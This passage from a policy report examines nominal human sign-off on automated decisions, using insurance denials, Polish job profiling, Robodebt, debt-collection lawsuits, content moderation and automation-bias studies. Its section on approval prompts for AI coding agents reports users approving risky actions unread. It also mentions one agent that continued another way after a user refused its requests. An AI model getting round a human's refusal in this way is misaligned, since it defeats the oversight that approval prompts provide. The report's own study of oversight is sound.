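A US Senate investigation reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) cites the report as confirming that the rate more than doubled after UnitedHealth began using NaviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The figures show that UnitedHealth refused care more often, but they can't separate the program's effect from that of other changes at the company, or show whether the doctors read the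 files.

The Minnesota court is hearing a proposed class action that the estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs brought in 2023. Federal law displaced several of their state-law claims. Their contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. As in the Cigna case, the insurer's promise let the plaintiffs challenge the role of software without relying on any law about AI.

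UnitedHealth wanted the court to start by examining only whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' cases. The court refused, and in March 2026 it ordered much broader disclosure. UnitedHealth must produce documents on how the program works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and what savings the company expected. It must also hand over performance evaluations and pay records for the staff who make recommendations about post-acute care, including medical directors. The court did not order the company to release the source code or the underlying data.

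Those personnel records could confirm or undermine STAT's account of the targets. UnitedHealth says the plaintiffs start from a "faulty premise" about how it uses the program, and the court has deferred that question. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification, and the case should be ready for trial in December 2027.

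### Polish job centres and Dutch childcare benefits

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring program to sort unemployed people into three groups. Those in the third group could get almost none of the regular help. The Berlin research institute HIIG puts their share at 33%.

*Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) describes how the program worked. The job centre already held the answers to eight of the program's 24 questions, such as the person's age and education, and a clerk filled in the other 16 during an interview by choosing from preset options. The program gave each answer 0 to 8 points, combined the points into two scores and recommended a group. The clerk could accept the recommendation without giving a reason, but had to justify changing it.

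Clerks changed the result in just under one case in 100, according to early statistics reported in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur give a figure below 4%. AlgorithmWatch reports that most clerks lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and that they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

Clerks in Poland accepted more than 96% of the profiling recommendations, but probably not because the recommendations were good. The labour ministry had tuned the formula to put about 60% of people in the middle group and 20% in each of the others, without any statistical analysis of what unemployed people needed. It later changed the intended split to 15, 70 and 15%. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work.

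The statistics still understate how much the clerks decided. Some clerks chose interview answers that would produce the group they wanted and then accepted the recommendation, so the records would show agreement with the program even though the clerk had determined the result. In some offices the computer's result was effectively final, while in others it was one part of a wider assessment. If the example agency reported a 4% override rate on its 300,000 human decisions, the 12,000 changed cases could plausibly count as genuinely reviewed, but the agency would need separate evidence that the other 288,000 had been.

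Poland dropped the system without settling whether the clerks' approval was genuine. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, went to court to obtain the questions and scoring rules, which the ministry had kept secret. In 2018, the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system because a ministerial regulation, rather than a statute passed by parliament, specified which personal data it could use. The government then abolished it.

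The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare benefit applications for officials to examine by hand. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reported that these officials received no explanation of why the model had given an application a high score. An official in that position can read the whole file but cannot test the model's reason for flagging it, and may take an ordinary mistake on a form as confirming the suspicion. The authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud.

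### Systems with no reviewer

Australia's Robodebt scheme was different because it largely removed the official who would have reviewed each case. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. The software spread the annual figure evenly over the year. If this suggested that someone had under-reported their income and the person did not disprove it, the system raised a debt.

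Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The software would have recorded earnings of A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, including those when she truthfully reported none. An official who looked at her payslips would have seen the mistake. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

Poland's automatic check of health insurance, e-WUŚ, also worked without a reviewer. It made thousands of mistakes because of inaccurate or outdated data, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). The government eventually let patients sign a statement disputing the result, see the doctor anyway and supply proof of insurance within two weeks. Unlike Robodebt's targets, these patients did not suffer the consequences of an error while they corrected it. The procedure still caused problems for migrants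 without a national ID number and homeless people without papers.

Systems like these are easy to classify because their decisions count as AI-made even under a simple signature rule. An enforcer can go straight to asking whether the law allows automation and how quickly people can get mistakes corrected.

### Laws that require a clinician's own review

State law already required more than a signature while Cigna was using PxDx. California's regulations required insurers to conduct a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims. Maryland required medical directors to be objective and flexible when evaluating cases under group health plans. Its insurance regulator told ProPublica that a director who rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty complying. Cigna nevertheless used PxDx for more than a decade before journalists obtained the scorecard.

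Newer laws describe the review in more detail. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or another qualified health professional must decide, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. A medical director cannot do this without seeing the patient's records. The law also lets the state regulator inspect the software.

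Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgment. The director may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. That would include a case manager's recommendation as well as a program's, so an insurer could not avoid the rule by placing an employee between the software and the doctor.

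Federal law limits the reach of these state laws, however. It governs Medicare Advantage, so the state laws would do little for the nursing home patients in the UnitedHealth case. It also largely exempts employers that fund their own health plans from state insurance rules. The federal Medicare agency has its own requirement for Medicare Advantage. It told STAT that an insurer may use an algorithm to predict a length of stay but may not end care based on that prediction alone, and that a qualified clinician must first reassess the patient.

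There is no good evidence yet that any of these rules have changed how doctors review denials. It would be more useful to compare how long medical directors spend on each denial, and whether they open the patient's records, before and after a law took effect than to count denials. A fall in denials would not show that reviews had improved, because an insurer could reject fewer claims and still have its doctors sign the remaining denials unread. Neither California's nor Arizona's law sets a minimum time per case.

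## How nominal review worked in credit, debt collection and content moderation

American mortgage companies and law firms were signing documents in bulk without reviewing them before modern AI, using ordinary databases and templates. Judges have since had to decide when this breaks the law.

### Foreclosure affidavits

In many American states, a lender must go to court to repossess a home. If the borrower does not contest the case, the lender can usually prove the debt with an affidavit, a sworn statement by an employee who claims personal knowledge of the loan records. After the housing crash of 2008, mortgage companies needed huge numbers of these affidavits. Jeffrey Stephan, who led a document team at the lender GMAC, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month without checking most of what they said. That is less than a minute per document in a month of 160 working hours.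 The practice became known as robo-signing.

In February 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers settled with the federal government and 49 states for about $25 billion, which also covered other abuses. The settlement required signers to review the records behind their affidavits. The companies had to employ enough people, give them reasonable time to check documents, and stop paying incentives that encouraged haste. Those three requirements addressed the conditions that had made real checking impossible. An enforcer can inspect staffing, time and incentives without knowing what any signer was thinking.

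### A law firm with 350,000 lawsuits

Debt-collection law firms used a similar process to sue people over unpaid credit cards. In July 2014, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, sued Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, a Georgia law firm. According to the CFPB's *Complaint* (2014), the firm filed more than 350,000 suits in that state from 2009 to 2013. It had hundreds of non-lawyer staff but never more than 16 lawyers at a time, and sometimes only eight.

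The support staff decided whom to sue, worked out how much each person owed and drafted the court papers. For some legal questions, such as whether a debt was too old to enforce, the lawyers relied on an automated system and the staff's research. The staff sent the finished suits in mail buckets to the lawyers, who checked them for spelling and grammar. The firm expected a lawyer to spend no more than a minute on each suit. One lawyer signed about 138,000 of them in two years, or some 1,300 a week. At that rate, a lawyer who did nothing else for 40 hours a week would have less than two minutes for each.

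Most of the people the firm sued either settled or failed to appear in court and lost by default. When people did respond, the firm's lawyers routinely dropped the case. They withdrew more than 40,000 suits after serving them, about one in nine, and people who hired a lawyer were almost four times as likely to see their case dismissed. The CFPB believed the firm often withdrew because it could not prove its claims, though it may sometimes have done so because fighting a small case cost more than the debt was worth. Either way, when a firm often withdraws suits that people contest, an enforcer has reason to ask what anyone checked before suing.

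### Meaningful attorney involvement

The CFPB relied mainly on the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, which forbids debt collectors to imply falsely that a communication comes from a lawyer. It did not need a law that set how long lawyers must spend on a lawsuit. In *Clomon*, a case about mass-produced collection letters, a federal appeals court held that a lawyer's signature implies that the lawyer controlled or supervised the process and formed an opinion about the debtor's case. If the lawyer did neither, the signature misleads the recipient. Courts call the missing element "meaningful attorney involvement".

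Another appeals court said in *Avila* that collectors want the signature because someone who gets a lawyer's letter "knows the price of poker has just gone up" and is more likely to pay. A collector who wants that effect must have a lawyer professionally involved in the debtor's file.

In *CFPB v. Hanna* (2015), the federal court in Georgia rejected the firm's argument that the doctrine should not cover lawsuits as well as letters. Hanna's firm had argued that a lawsuit truthfully tells people that someone is suing them. The court reasoned that people who are sued are likely to believe a lawyer has looked at their account and found the claim valid, so they may pay a debt they don't owe or give up without a defence. The firm also complained that nobody had defined the standard. The judge accepted that there was no specific test and that each case depends on its facts, but thought lawyers could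 understand that skimming a document for typing errors differs from reviewing a client's claim.

A signature rule might have missed all this. According to a footnote in the ruling, a lawyer's signature on court papers in Georgia at the time certified only that the lawyer had read them and was not filing them to cause delay, so a lawyer who skimmed the page could arguably sign truthfully. The law on deception covered more because it depended on what the signature led the recipient to believe. In *Taylor v. Quall* (2007), however, a federal court in California suggested limiting the doctrine to mass letters signed by lawyers who never saw the files.

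The Georgia ruling only allowed the case to proceed, and the parties settled before trial. The firm neither admitted nor denied the allegations and agreed to a penalty of $3.1 million, which is less than $9 for each Georgia suit. Under the court's *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order* (2016), the lawyer responsible for a suit must now do the following before the firm files it:

- log into the debtor's account with software that records the access;
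- review original account documents that show the person's name, part of the account number, the amount claimed and, for a contract claim, the terms;
- confirm by methods with a proven record of accuracy that the debt is not too old, that no bankruptcy covers it, and that the firm has the right person and address; and
- certify, in writing or electronically, that the suit complies with the order.

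This is a sensible division of work. The lawyer may rely on software to check for a bankruptcy if the software has proved reliable, but must personally look at the evidence of the debt. The order sets no minimum review time, so a lawyer could still open the documents and certify the suit within seconds. But the firm can no longer sue unless it holds the documents, which should stop many unprovable claims even if the lawyer's review is poor.

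### Four seconds on one file

Software at the New Jersey law firm Pressler & Pressler drafted a suit against Daniel Bock and placed it in an electronic queue for approval. Bock later sued the firm, and computer records described in *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler LLP* (2017) show that a lawyer had the file open for four seconds before approving it. He reviewed 673 suits that day, approved 663 and rejected ten. At four seconds each, the whole queue would have taken him about 45 minutes.

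The ten rejections give an override rate of about 1.5%. He may have spotted obvious errors on the screen, but, as with the Polish job-centre clerks, the rate gives no information about the cases he approved.

The trial court ruled for Bock in 2014. The judge wrote, "Whatever reasonable attorney review may be, a four-second scan is not it" (quoted in the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Third Circuit Mulls Over Definition of Meaningful Attorney Involvement*, 2015). But *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP* states that there was nothing wrong with preparing suits almost entirely by automation and non-lawyers, since the law "does not mandate drudgery". The appeals court later set the judgment aside over standing (whether Bock had suffered an injury that entitled him to sue), and the trial court entered it again in 2017.

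The CFPB reached its own settlement with Pressler & Pressler in April 2016. It found that the firm had filed hundreds of thousands of suits in New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania between 2009 and 2014. The firm's lawyers generally spent less than a few minutes on each case, and sometimes less than 30 seconds, according to the CFPB. Its website listed 19 lawyers and more than 280 employees, as American Banker's *CFPB Charges Debt Collection Firm over Robo Lawsuits* noted.

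In American Banker's *Law Firm Responds to CFPB's Legal Action*, the firm defended the short reviews by comparing its lawyers to doctors. A nurse takes the patient's history and arranges tests, so the doctor can diagnose quickly from the results, especially in a routine case. A quick final decision can indeed be sound if somebody competent examined the evidence earlier. But the nurse has seen the patient, and according to the law firm Carlton Fields' *CFPB Sanctions Law Firm and Debt Buyer For Failing to Review*, nobody at the sanctioned firm or its client reviewed the original account documents. The client sent spreadsheets, which the firm's software turned into court papers.

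Pressler & Pressler and two partners paid $1 million, and New Century, a client that bought unpaid debts, paid $1.5 million. They also had to obtain and review account documents before suing, and the firm had to keep an electronic record of its procedures. The firm's announcement pointed out that the settlement included no compensation for consumers and left earlier court judgments standing (Pressler and Pressler, 2016), so people who had lost by default to unreviewed suits got nothing from it.

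### The case the regulator lost

The CFPB lost a similar case against Weltman, Weinberg & Reis, an Ohio law firm that sent 4.2 million demand letters between July 2011 and October 2017. The letters carried the words "Attorneys at Law" and were signed in the firm's name. No lawyer had to look at an individual account before a letter was sent, and the firm's lawyers formed no professional judgment about whether the debt was valid. After a trial, the judge nevertheless found in the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2018) that lawyers were "meaningfully and substantially involved".

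The lawyers' involvement came earlier in the process. They vetted the firm's clients, sampled account documents, wrote the letter templates and set the criteria outside companies used to screen out people who should not receive a letter. They also trained and supervised the staff. An advisory jury thought the letters were misleading in some way but agreed that the lawyers had been meaningfully involved. The judge added that the CFPB had shown no evidence that any consumer was harmed or paid because of the words on the letterhead.

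The ruling may be right about demand letters, which are a smaller step than a lawsuit, and Weltman did require a lawyer to review an account before suing. But applied to a delegation cap, its reasoning would let an organisation count millions of automated decisions as human because qualified people had designed the process. Under the British regulator's draft guidance, by contrast, design work does not count as involvement in a decision. A cap would have to say that a person must be involved in each case, because "meaningful" involvement can be read either way.

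### What carries over to AI recommendations

The kinds of evidence used in these cases would also work well against nominal review of AI recommendations. Many of the systems that produce the recommendations can also record who opened a file and how long it was open, and an enforcer can use those records against a reviewer just as Bock used them against a lawyer. Staffing figures alone would not expose nominal sign-off at the example agency, because it employs enough reviewers to spend more than a minute on each of its 300,000 human decisions. If they spent only one minute on each, they could sign them all in an eighth of their working year.

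The legal theory is harder to apply elsewhere because it relied on people taking a lawyer's signature as a promise that the lawyer had reviewed the case. A letter from a benefits agency may not even imply who examined the case. The patients suing Cigna and UnitedHealth could make a related argument only because their plan documents said that medical staff would decide. Legislators could require every decision letter to state who reviewed the case, so that a false statement would itself be a deception.

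A lawyer can check the sum in a lawsuit against an account statement, but no such document exists for a prediction of how long a patient will need nursing care. The reviewer has to form a separate judgment, so a log showing that she opened the right file is weaker evidence that she reviewed the case. If AI also summarised the file for her, the Hanna order's requirement to review original documents would become more important, because a reviewer who read only the summary would be checking the software's recommendation against the software's own account of the facts.

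By July 2026, the regulator that brought these cases had permanently dismissed 23 enforcement actions that were pending when President Trump took office, according to a critical memo, *CFPB Enforcement Actions Dismissed or Terminated Under Trump's CFPB* (2026), by Protect Borrowers, Consumer Federation of America, and Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund. Letting affected people sue, as Bock did, may be one safeguard against such a change of policy.

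### Loan officers and credit scores

Lenders hold both the credit score and the final decision, so they can easily count how often loan officers depart from the score. They track these overrides internally, calling an approval below the cut-off a low-side override and a refusal above it a high-side override. But they seldom publish the figures, and public evidence on override rates is thin. The refusals of low-scoring applicants in the SCHUFA case suggest few low-side overrides but do not give a measured rate. Many applications never reach a loan officer, including the credit-card applications whose automated refusal led to a fine in Hamburg.

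Even good override figures could mislead. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) studied a lender that based its decisions on hard data and rewarded loan officers for volume. Officers increasingly re-entered an applicant's information until the result passed the cut-off. Loans that needed more attempts were more likely to default, which suggests that officers were manipulating the data. The bank's records would show officers following the score, even when they had re-entered data to get the score they wanted. Some Polish job-centre clerks did much the same with interview answers.

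Bank supervisors have reason to watch overrides, because frequent ones can mean that the scoring model works badly or that officers favour some applicants over others. This is another reason why a delegation cap should not count only overrides as human decisions.

### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a platform may let software remove a post without any human involvement. If the user complains, Article 20 requires the platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". People who never complain get no human review, and the Cigna case suggests that they may be the great majority.

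The wording leaves a gap much like the one in the Weltman case. A platform could argue that staff supervise its complaint system if they set the rules and inspect a sample, while software decides each complaint. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, refer to "human review where automated means are used", which supports a stricter reading. But neither passage specifies what a reviewer must see or how long a review should take.

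Content moderators can also lack the information they need to review a decision. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook's and Instagram's appeal systems did not appear to let users explain their case or supply supporting evidence. A moderator in such a system might have plenty of time and full authority but would have little information beyond what was used to make the first decision.

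### How platforms label their decisions

The Digital Services Act also created a public record of automation. When a platform removes or restricts content, it must give the user a statement of reasons, and all but the smallest platforms must send a copy to a database run by the European Commission. Each entry records whether software detected the content and whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. Counting these entries would give a figure close to the one needed to enforce a numerical cap.

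The platforms choose the labels themselves, and early studies found that they chose them inconsistently. In *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023) analysed 156 million entries from a two-month period. Most platforms reported that automation detected and decided the majority of cases, but X, formerly Twitter, reported no automation. TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X. Differences in content and policy may explain part of that gap, but an enforcer could not safely assume that the two companies' figures measured the same thing.

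*The DSA's Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) examined 353 million entries that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. A considerable fraction of the data was inconsistent, and X had the most inconsistencies. The comparison could not establish which of a platform's conflicting accounts was right.

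Since July 2025, platforms have had to collect the data for their transparency reports in a common format, which should make comparisons easier. "Partially automated" is still the hardest category to interpret, because it could describe a moderator who watched a whole video after software flagged it, or one who clicked to confirm a removal without looking. The database has no field for the time a person spent on the decision.

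### How much moderators handle

Figures on moderators' workloads are incomplete, and the clearest public estimate is old. Barrett (2020), in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, reported that about 15,000 people reviewed some three million items a day for Facebook. That is about 200 items each, or roughly two and a half minutes per item in an eight-hour shift without breaks. If a third of the moderators were off, the rest would have had about 96 seconds per item.

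These averages cannot show whether the reviews were genuine. A moderator can recognise an obvious spam advertisement in three seconds, but needs longer to judge a ten-minute video or a joke in an unfamiliar dialect. The mix of cases also changes as software improves. TikTok said in 2025 that automation identified and took down more than 85% of the content removed for breaking the platform's rules. If software handles the easy cases, moderators get the harder ones, and a handle time that was once sufficient may become too short.

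## Why reviewers approve what they are shown

Reviewers sign off without reviewing for several reasons, which often occur together but need different remedies. More time per item would help an overloaded content moderator, but it would do much less for a reviewer who trusts the software too readily, sees only its recommendation, or has a manager who objects to every refusal. An enforcer who finds thousands of approvals given without review therefore still has to work out what caused them.

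### Too much trust in the software

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation over contrary evidence, is easiest to demonstrate in medicine, where researchers can know the right answer. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with classifications suggested by AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, even among those with experience. They had the images and knew how to read them, so missing information cannot explain the result.

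The form of the advice may matter too. Spatola (2026) summarises his experiments in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. Over time, people relied more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their own deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, this habit made them worse at spotting even obvious errors. The article gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its scale. If he is right, a short pilot could make a system look successful because staff work faster and their vigilance has not yet declined. An agency could counter the habit by asking reviewers for their own assessment before showing them the recommendation.

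One remedy is to warn reviewers about automation bias. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, expects overseers to remain aware of it. But awareness of a danger may not make people review more closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents, programs that write software and may ask permission before they run a command or open a file. Among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with such agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The habits were self-reported, and knowing about leaks differs from knowing about one's own bias, but the result is discouraging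 for training that consists of warnings.

Automation bias is also hard to prove in a single case. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that oversight under Article 14 has to protect fundamental rights as well as catch inaccurate outputs. In hiring, European courts judge discrimination largely by context, so an enforcer may have no agreed correct outcome to compare with the reviewer's choice.

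### Professionals who mostly ignored the software

People do not always defer. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment run for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between two applicants for a job or a loan twelve times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

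One group of participants decided alone. A second group saw grades from a program that used gender and nationality, and it favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. A third group saw grades from a program that ignored both characteristics. The researchers told participants which kind of program they had.

Most participants would have earned more by following either program. Even when the program graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only slightly more often than chance, about 55% of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair program than the biased one. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore report algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

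Even so, the advice changed the results. Participants who decided alone favoured women. Those who used the fair program showed no such preference, and those who used the biased one discriminated against women. Personal preferences mattered about as much with the software as without it. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, says that professionals were equally likely to follow either program but omits how seldom they did so. A reader could mistake this for blind deference.

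The experiment had no manager or backlog, and participants earned only a few euros. Its results may also differ from the radiologists' because of the task. In interviews, participants said they could judge an applicant's particular situation better than software, whereas the EDPS observes that people tend to defer when they feel unqualified to challenge a specialised system. Frequent disagreement may reflect favouritism rather than careful review, as with loan officers' overrides.

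### Too many cases

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests at a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Pull requests are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

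The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Approvals without a comment, or silent approvals, stayed at around half of all changes, even though the number of changes had tripled. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month but gave twice as many silent approvals. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful work, and they let most of the extra changes through.

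Reviewers who approve a change without comment may still have read it carefully, and the company deliberately moved much of its review to AI, so time pressure was not the only influence. The study also covers only one firm, which did not assign AI tools at random. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so the lost reviews may have prevented few serious mistakes, although that measure misses many defects.

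Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites evidence that when patent examiners are promoted and get fewer hours for each application, they search less, grant more patents and grant weaker ones on average. Promotion presumably does not make examiners less competent, so the shorter time is a likely cause.

Reviewers who are short of time may still try to look at everything. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check AI grades on 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many checked every grade and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline answers or on the AI's known weaknesses. This is a sensible way to catch errors, but under a delegation cap the grades they skipped would count as AI decisions, as with spot-checks.

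### Errors that seldom appear

Reviewers can become less careful when software rarely makes errors. According to research that Naito cites, they then miss a disproportionate share of the errors that remain.

Approval prompts for AI agents are a good place to observe this because nearly all the requests are harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* states that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. The software blog Hyrax describes a test in which people blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% overall and did not get worse over time.

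Anthropic used its comparison to justify replacing most manual approval with that kind of automated check, so independent researchers should repeat the test. The decline within a session may come from tiredness as well as the rarity of danger. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that people may approve repeatedly out of habit or a need to keep moving, and warns against reading this as growing trust.

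Suppose the example agency's software is wrong in 5% of the 300,000 cases that people sign each year, and reviewers catch 60% of the 15,000 errors. They correct 9,000 and miss 6,000. The agency then buys better software that is wrong in 1% of cases, and its reviewers relax and catch 20% of the 3,000 errors. They now miss only 2,400, so the public is better off, but they correct only 600 of the 300,000 decisions they sign. More time per case would not necessarily help them, since they could spend it confirming correct recommendations. Adding seeded cases, which are test cases with a recommendation known to be wrong, would give reviewers more errors to find.

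### Nothing to check the recommendation against

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. In 31 reports the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effects. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A user who sees only the script's name can't judge that code, however sceptical they are or however long they take. A clerk who sees a risk score and a recommendation to refuse is in much the same position.

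Having something concrete to examine does seem to help reviewers. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected the exact changes to their code skipped close review less often when approving four risky types of action, including destructive commands and access to passwords and other secrets. General diligence made little difference. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

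Clear descriptions alone do not stop people from approving actions they never requested. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 34 people without a software background to approve or refuse all 18 actions of a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants read a clear description of each action, spent about eight seconds per action and approved 96 of the 238 unrequested ones, or 40%. They were selective, since 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Participants therefore probably approved some actions because they welcomed the help, so 40% overstates how careless they were.

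Agencies often respond by adding an explanation of how the software reached its result, but this can make reviewers' decisions worse. The EDPS cites an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressant treatments, in which a wrong recommendation with a simple, readable explanation made their choices significantly less accurate. An explanation comes from the same system as the recommendation, so it may repeat the same mistake. To catch it, the reviewer needs the payslip, the medical record or a conversation with the applicant.

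### Trouble for people who disagree

A reviewer who follows a wrong recommendation can blame the software, but she alone is responsible if she rejects one that later proves right. The EDPS names fear of blame as a reason people with the formal power to override do not use it. In some Polish job centres, managers discouraged or prohibited changes to the computer's result because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff processed debt notices without proper review under targets that rewarded volume. NaviHealth's targets for nursing home stays put similar pressure on case managers.

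Employers may not need open threats to get reviewers to approve what they are shown. After their experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues held interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, who saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software.

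Disagreement can be futile as well as risky. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from an AI agent, which then continued another way. A benefits clerk would also soon learn that refusing is pointless if the cases she refused kept returning to her queue until she approved them.

All this evidence comes from cases and interviews. An experiment that gave two groups of reviewers the same files and penalised only one group for overriding recommendations would measure the effect much better. But an enforcer does not need to wait for such an experiment before asking an agency to drop a target, or to require the same justification for accepting a recommendation as for rejecting it.

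### Twelve mistaken assumptions

Agencies that rely on human oversight often assume none of these problems will arise. The EDPS lists twelve assumptions it considers too optimistic, each with an example.

| Mistaken assumption | The EDPS's example |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky in 2016 |
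| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed serious conditions such as heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence human judgment | Radiologists read mammograms less accurately after wrong AI suggestions |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises the system | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed a program's predictions of reoffending |
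| The person has the authority to decide | An advisory group could not change the algorithm that adjusted British exam grades in 2020 |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic control system before two fatal crashes |
| The person has the practical means to override | Polish job-centre clerks had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines |
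| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose worse treatments after wrong advice with a simple explanation |
| Oversight can make up for a faulty system | Many doctors could not confidently challenge unsafe cancer treatment advice from IBM's Watson |
| The person knows what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked the training to interpret risk scores for domestic violence |
| The person is able to do the task | The safety driver of a self-driving Uber was watching television when it killed a pedestrian in 2018 |
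| The person intends to protect those affected | Robodebt staff worked to targets for the volume of debt notices |

Several examples concern vehicles, where a person has seconds to react, so they apply poorly to an office where a file can wait until tomorrow. The EDPS's practical advice applies better: where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should presume that the process is automated. This is much like the default that a cap needs for doubtful cases.

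### Ben Green's objection and what a cap is for

Ben Green draws a more radical conclusion than the EDPS. In 2022 he surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, and argued that people mostly cannot provide the required oversight. He concluded that the policies do harm by making faulty systems look acceptable, because an agency can answer its critics by pointing to the official who checks each case.

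Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one for that kind of decision at all and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. This moves the burden from the person reviewing individual decisions to the agency that chose the algorithm.

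The experiments largely support Green's premise if the purpose of review is to correct errors. The radiologists followed bad advice, and the professionals in the Commission's study were influenced by a biased program and didn't make full use of a fair one. Oversight is also usually judged by accuracy. The EDPS defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, so a reviewer who studies a case and agrees gets little credit.

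A legislature may also want a cap because it fears, as Kulveit and colleagues do, that institutions will stop depending on people. It will then want officials to keep the practical ability to refuse. On this view, a reviewer's ability to refuse matters even if the reviewer does not outperform the software, just as a soldier's ability to refuse an order matters even if he almost never uses it and is no better a strategist than his general.

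The reviewing official must actually review the case and know enough about it to recognise a reason to refuse, including one the software was never designed to consider. Her refusal must take effect without harming her career, and she must answer for the decision either way. An official who would approve anything put before her is not in charge, so a nominal sign-off fails to keep her in charge just as it fails to catch errors. The interviews in the Commission's study are troubling here too, because reviewers who will not challenge their employer's guidelines may keep managers in charge but do not provide the independent check of an official who can refuse.

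Keeping people in charge also means that they will sometimes reject sound recommendations for bad reasons. Participants in the Commission's study overrode a fair program partly to suit their own preferences, which in a real agency would have harmed the rejected applicant. A legislature that adopts a cap to keep people in charge has to accept some additional mistakes and have someone review overrides as well as approvals.

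Green's proposal and a cap can work together. Public approval would determine whether an agency may use the software at all, and the cap would set how many decisions must still go through a person. His demand for evidence would improve the cap, since an agency would have to show before using the software that its reviewers refuse when they have reason to.

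## Keeping logs that show who decided

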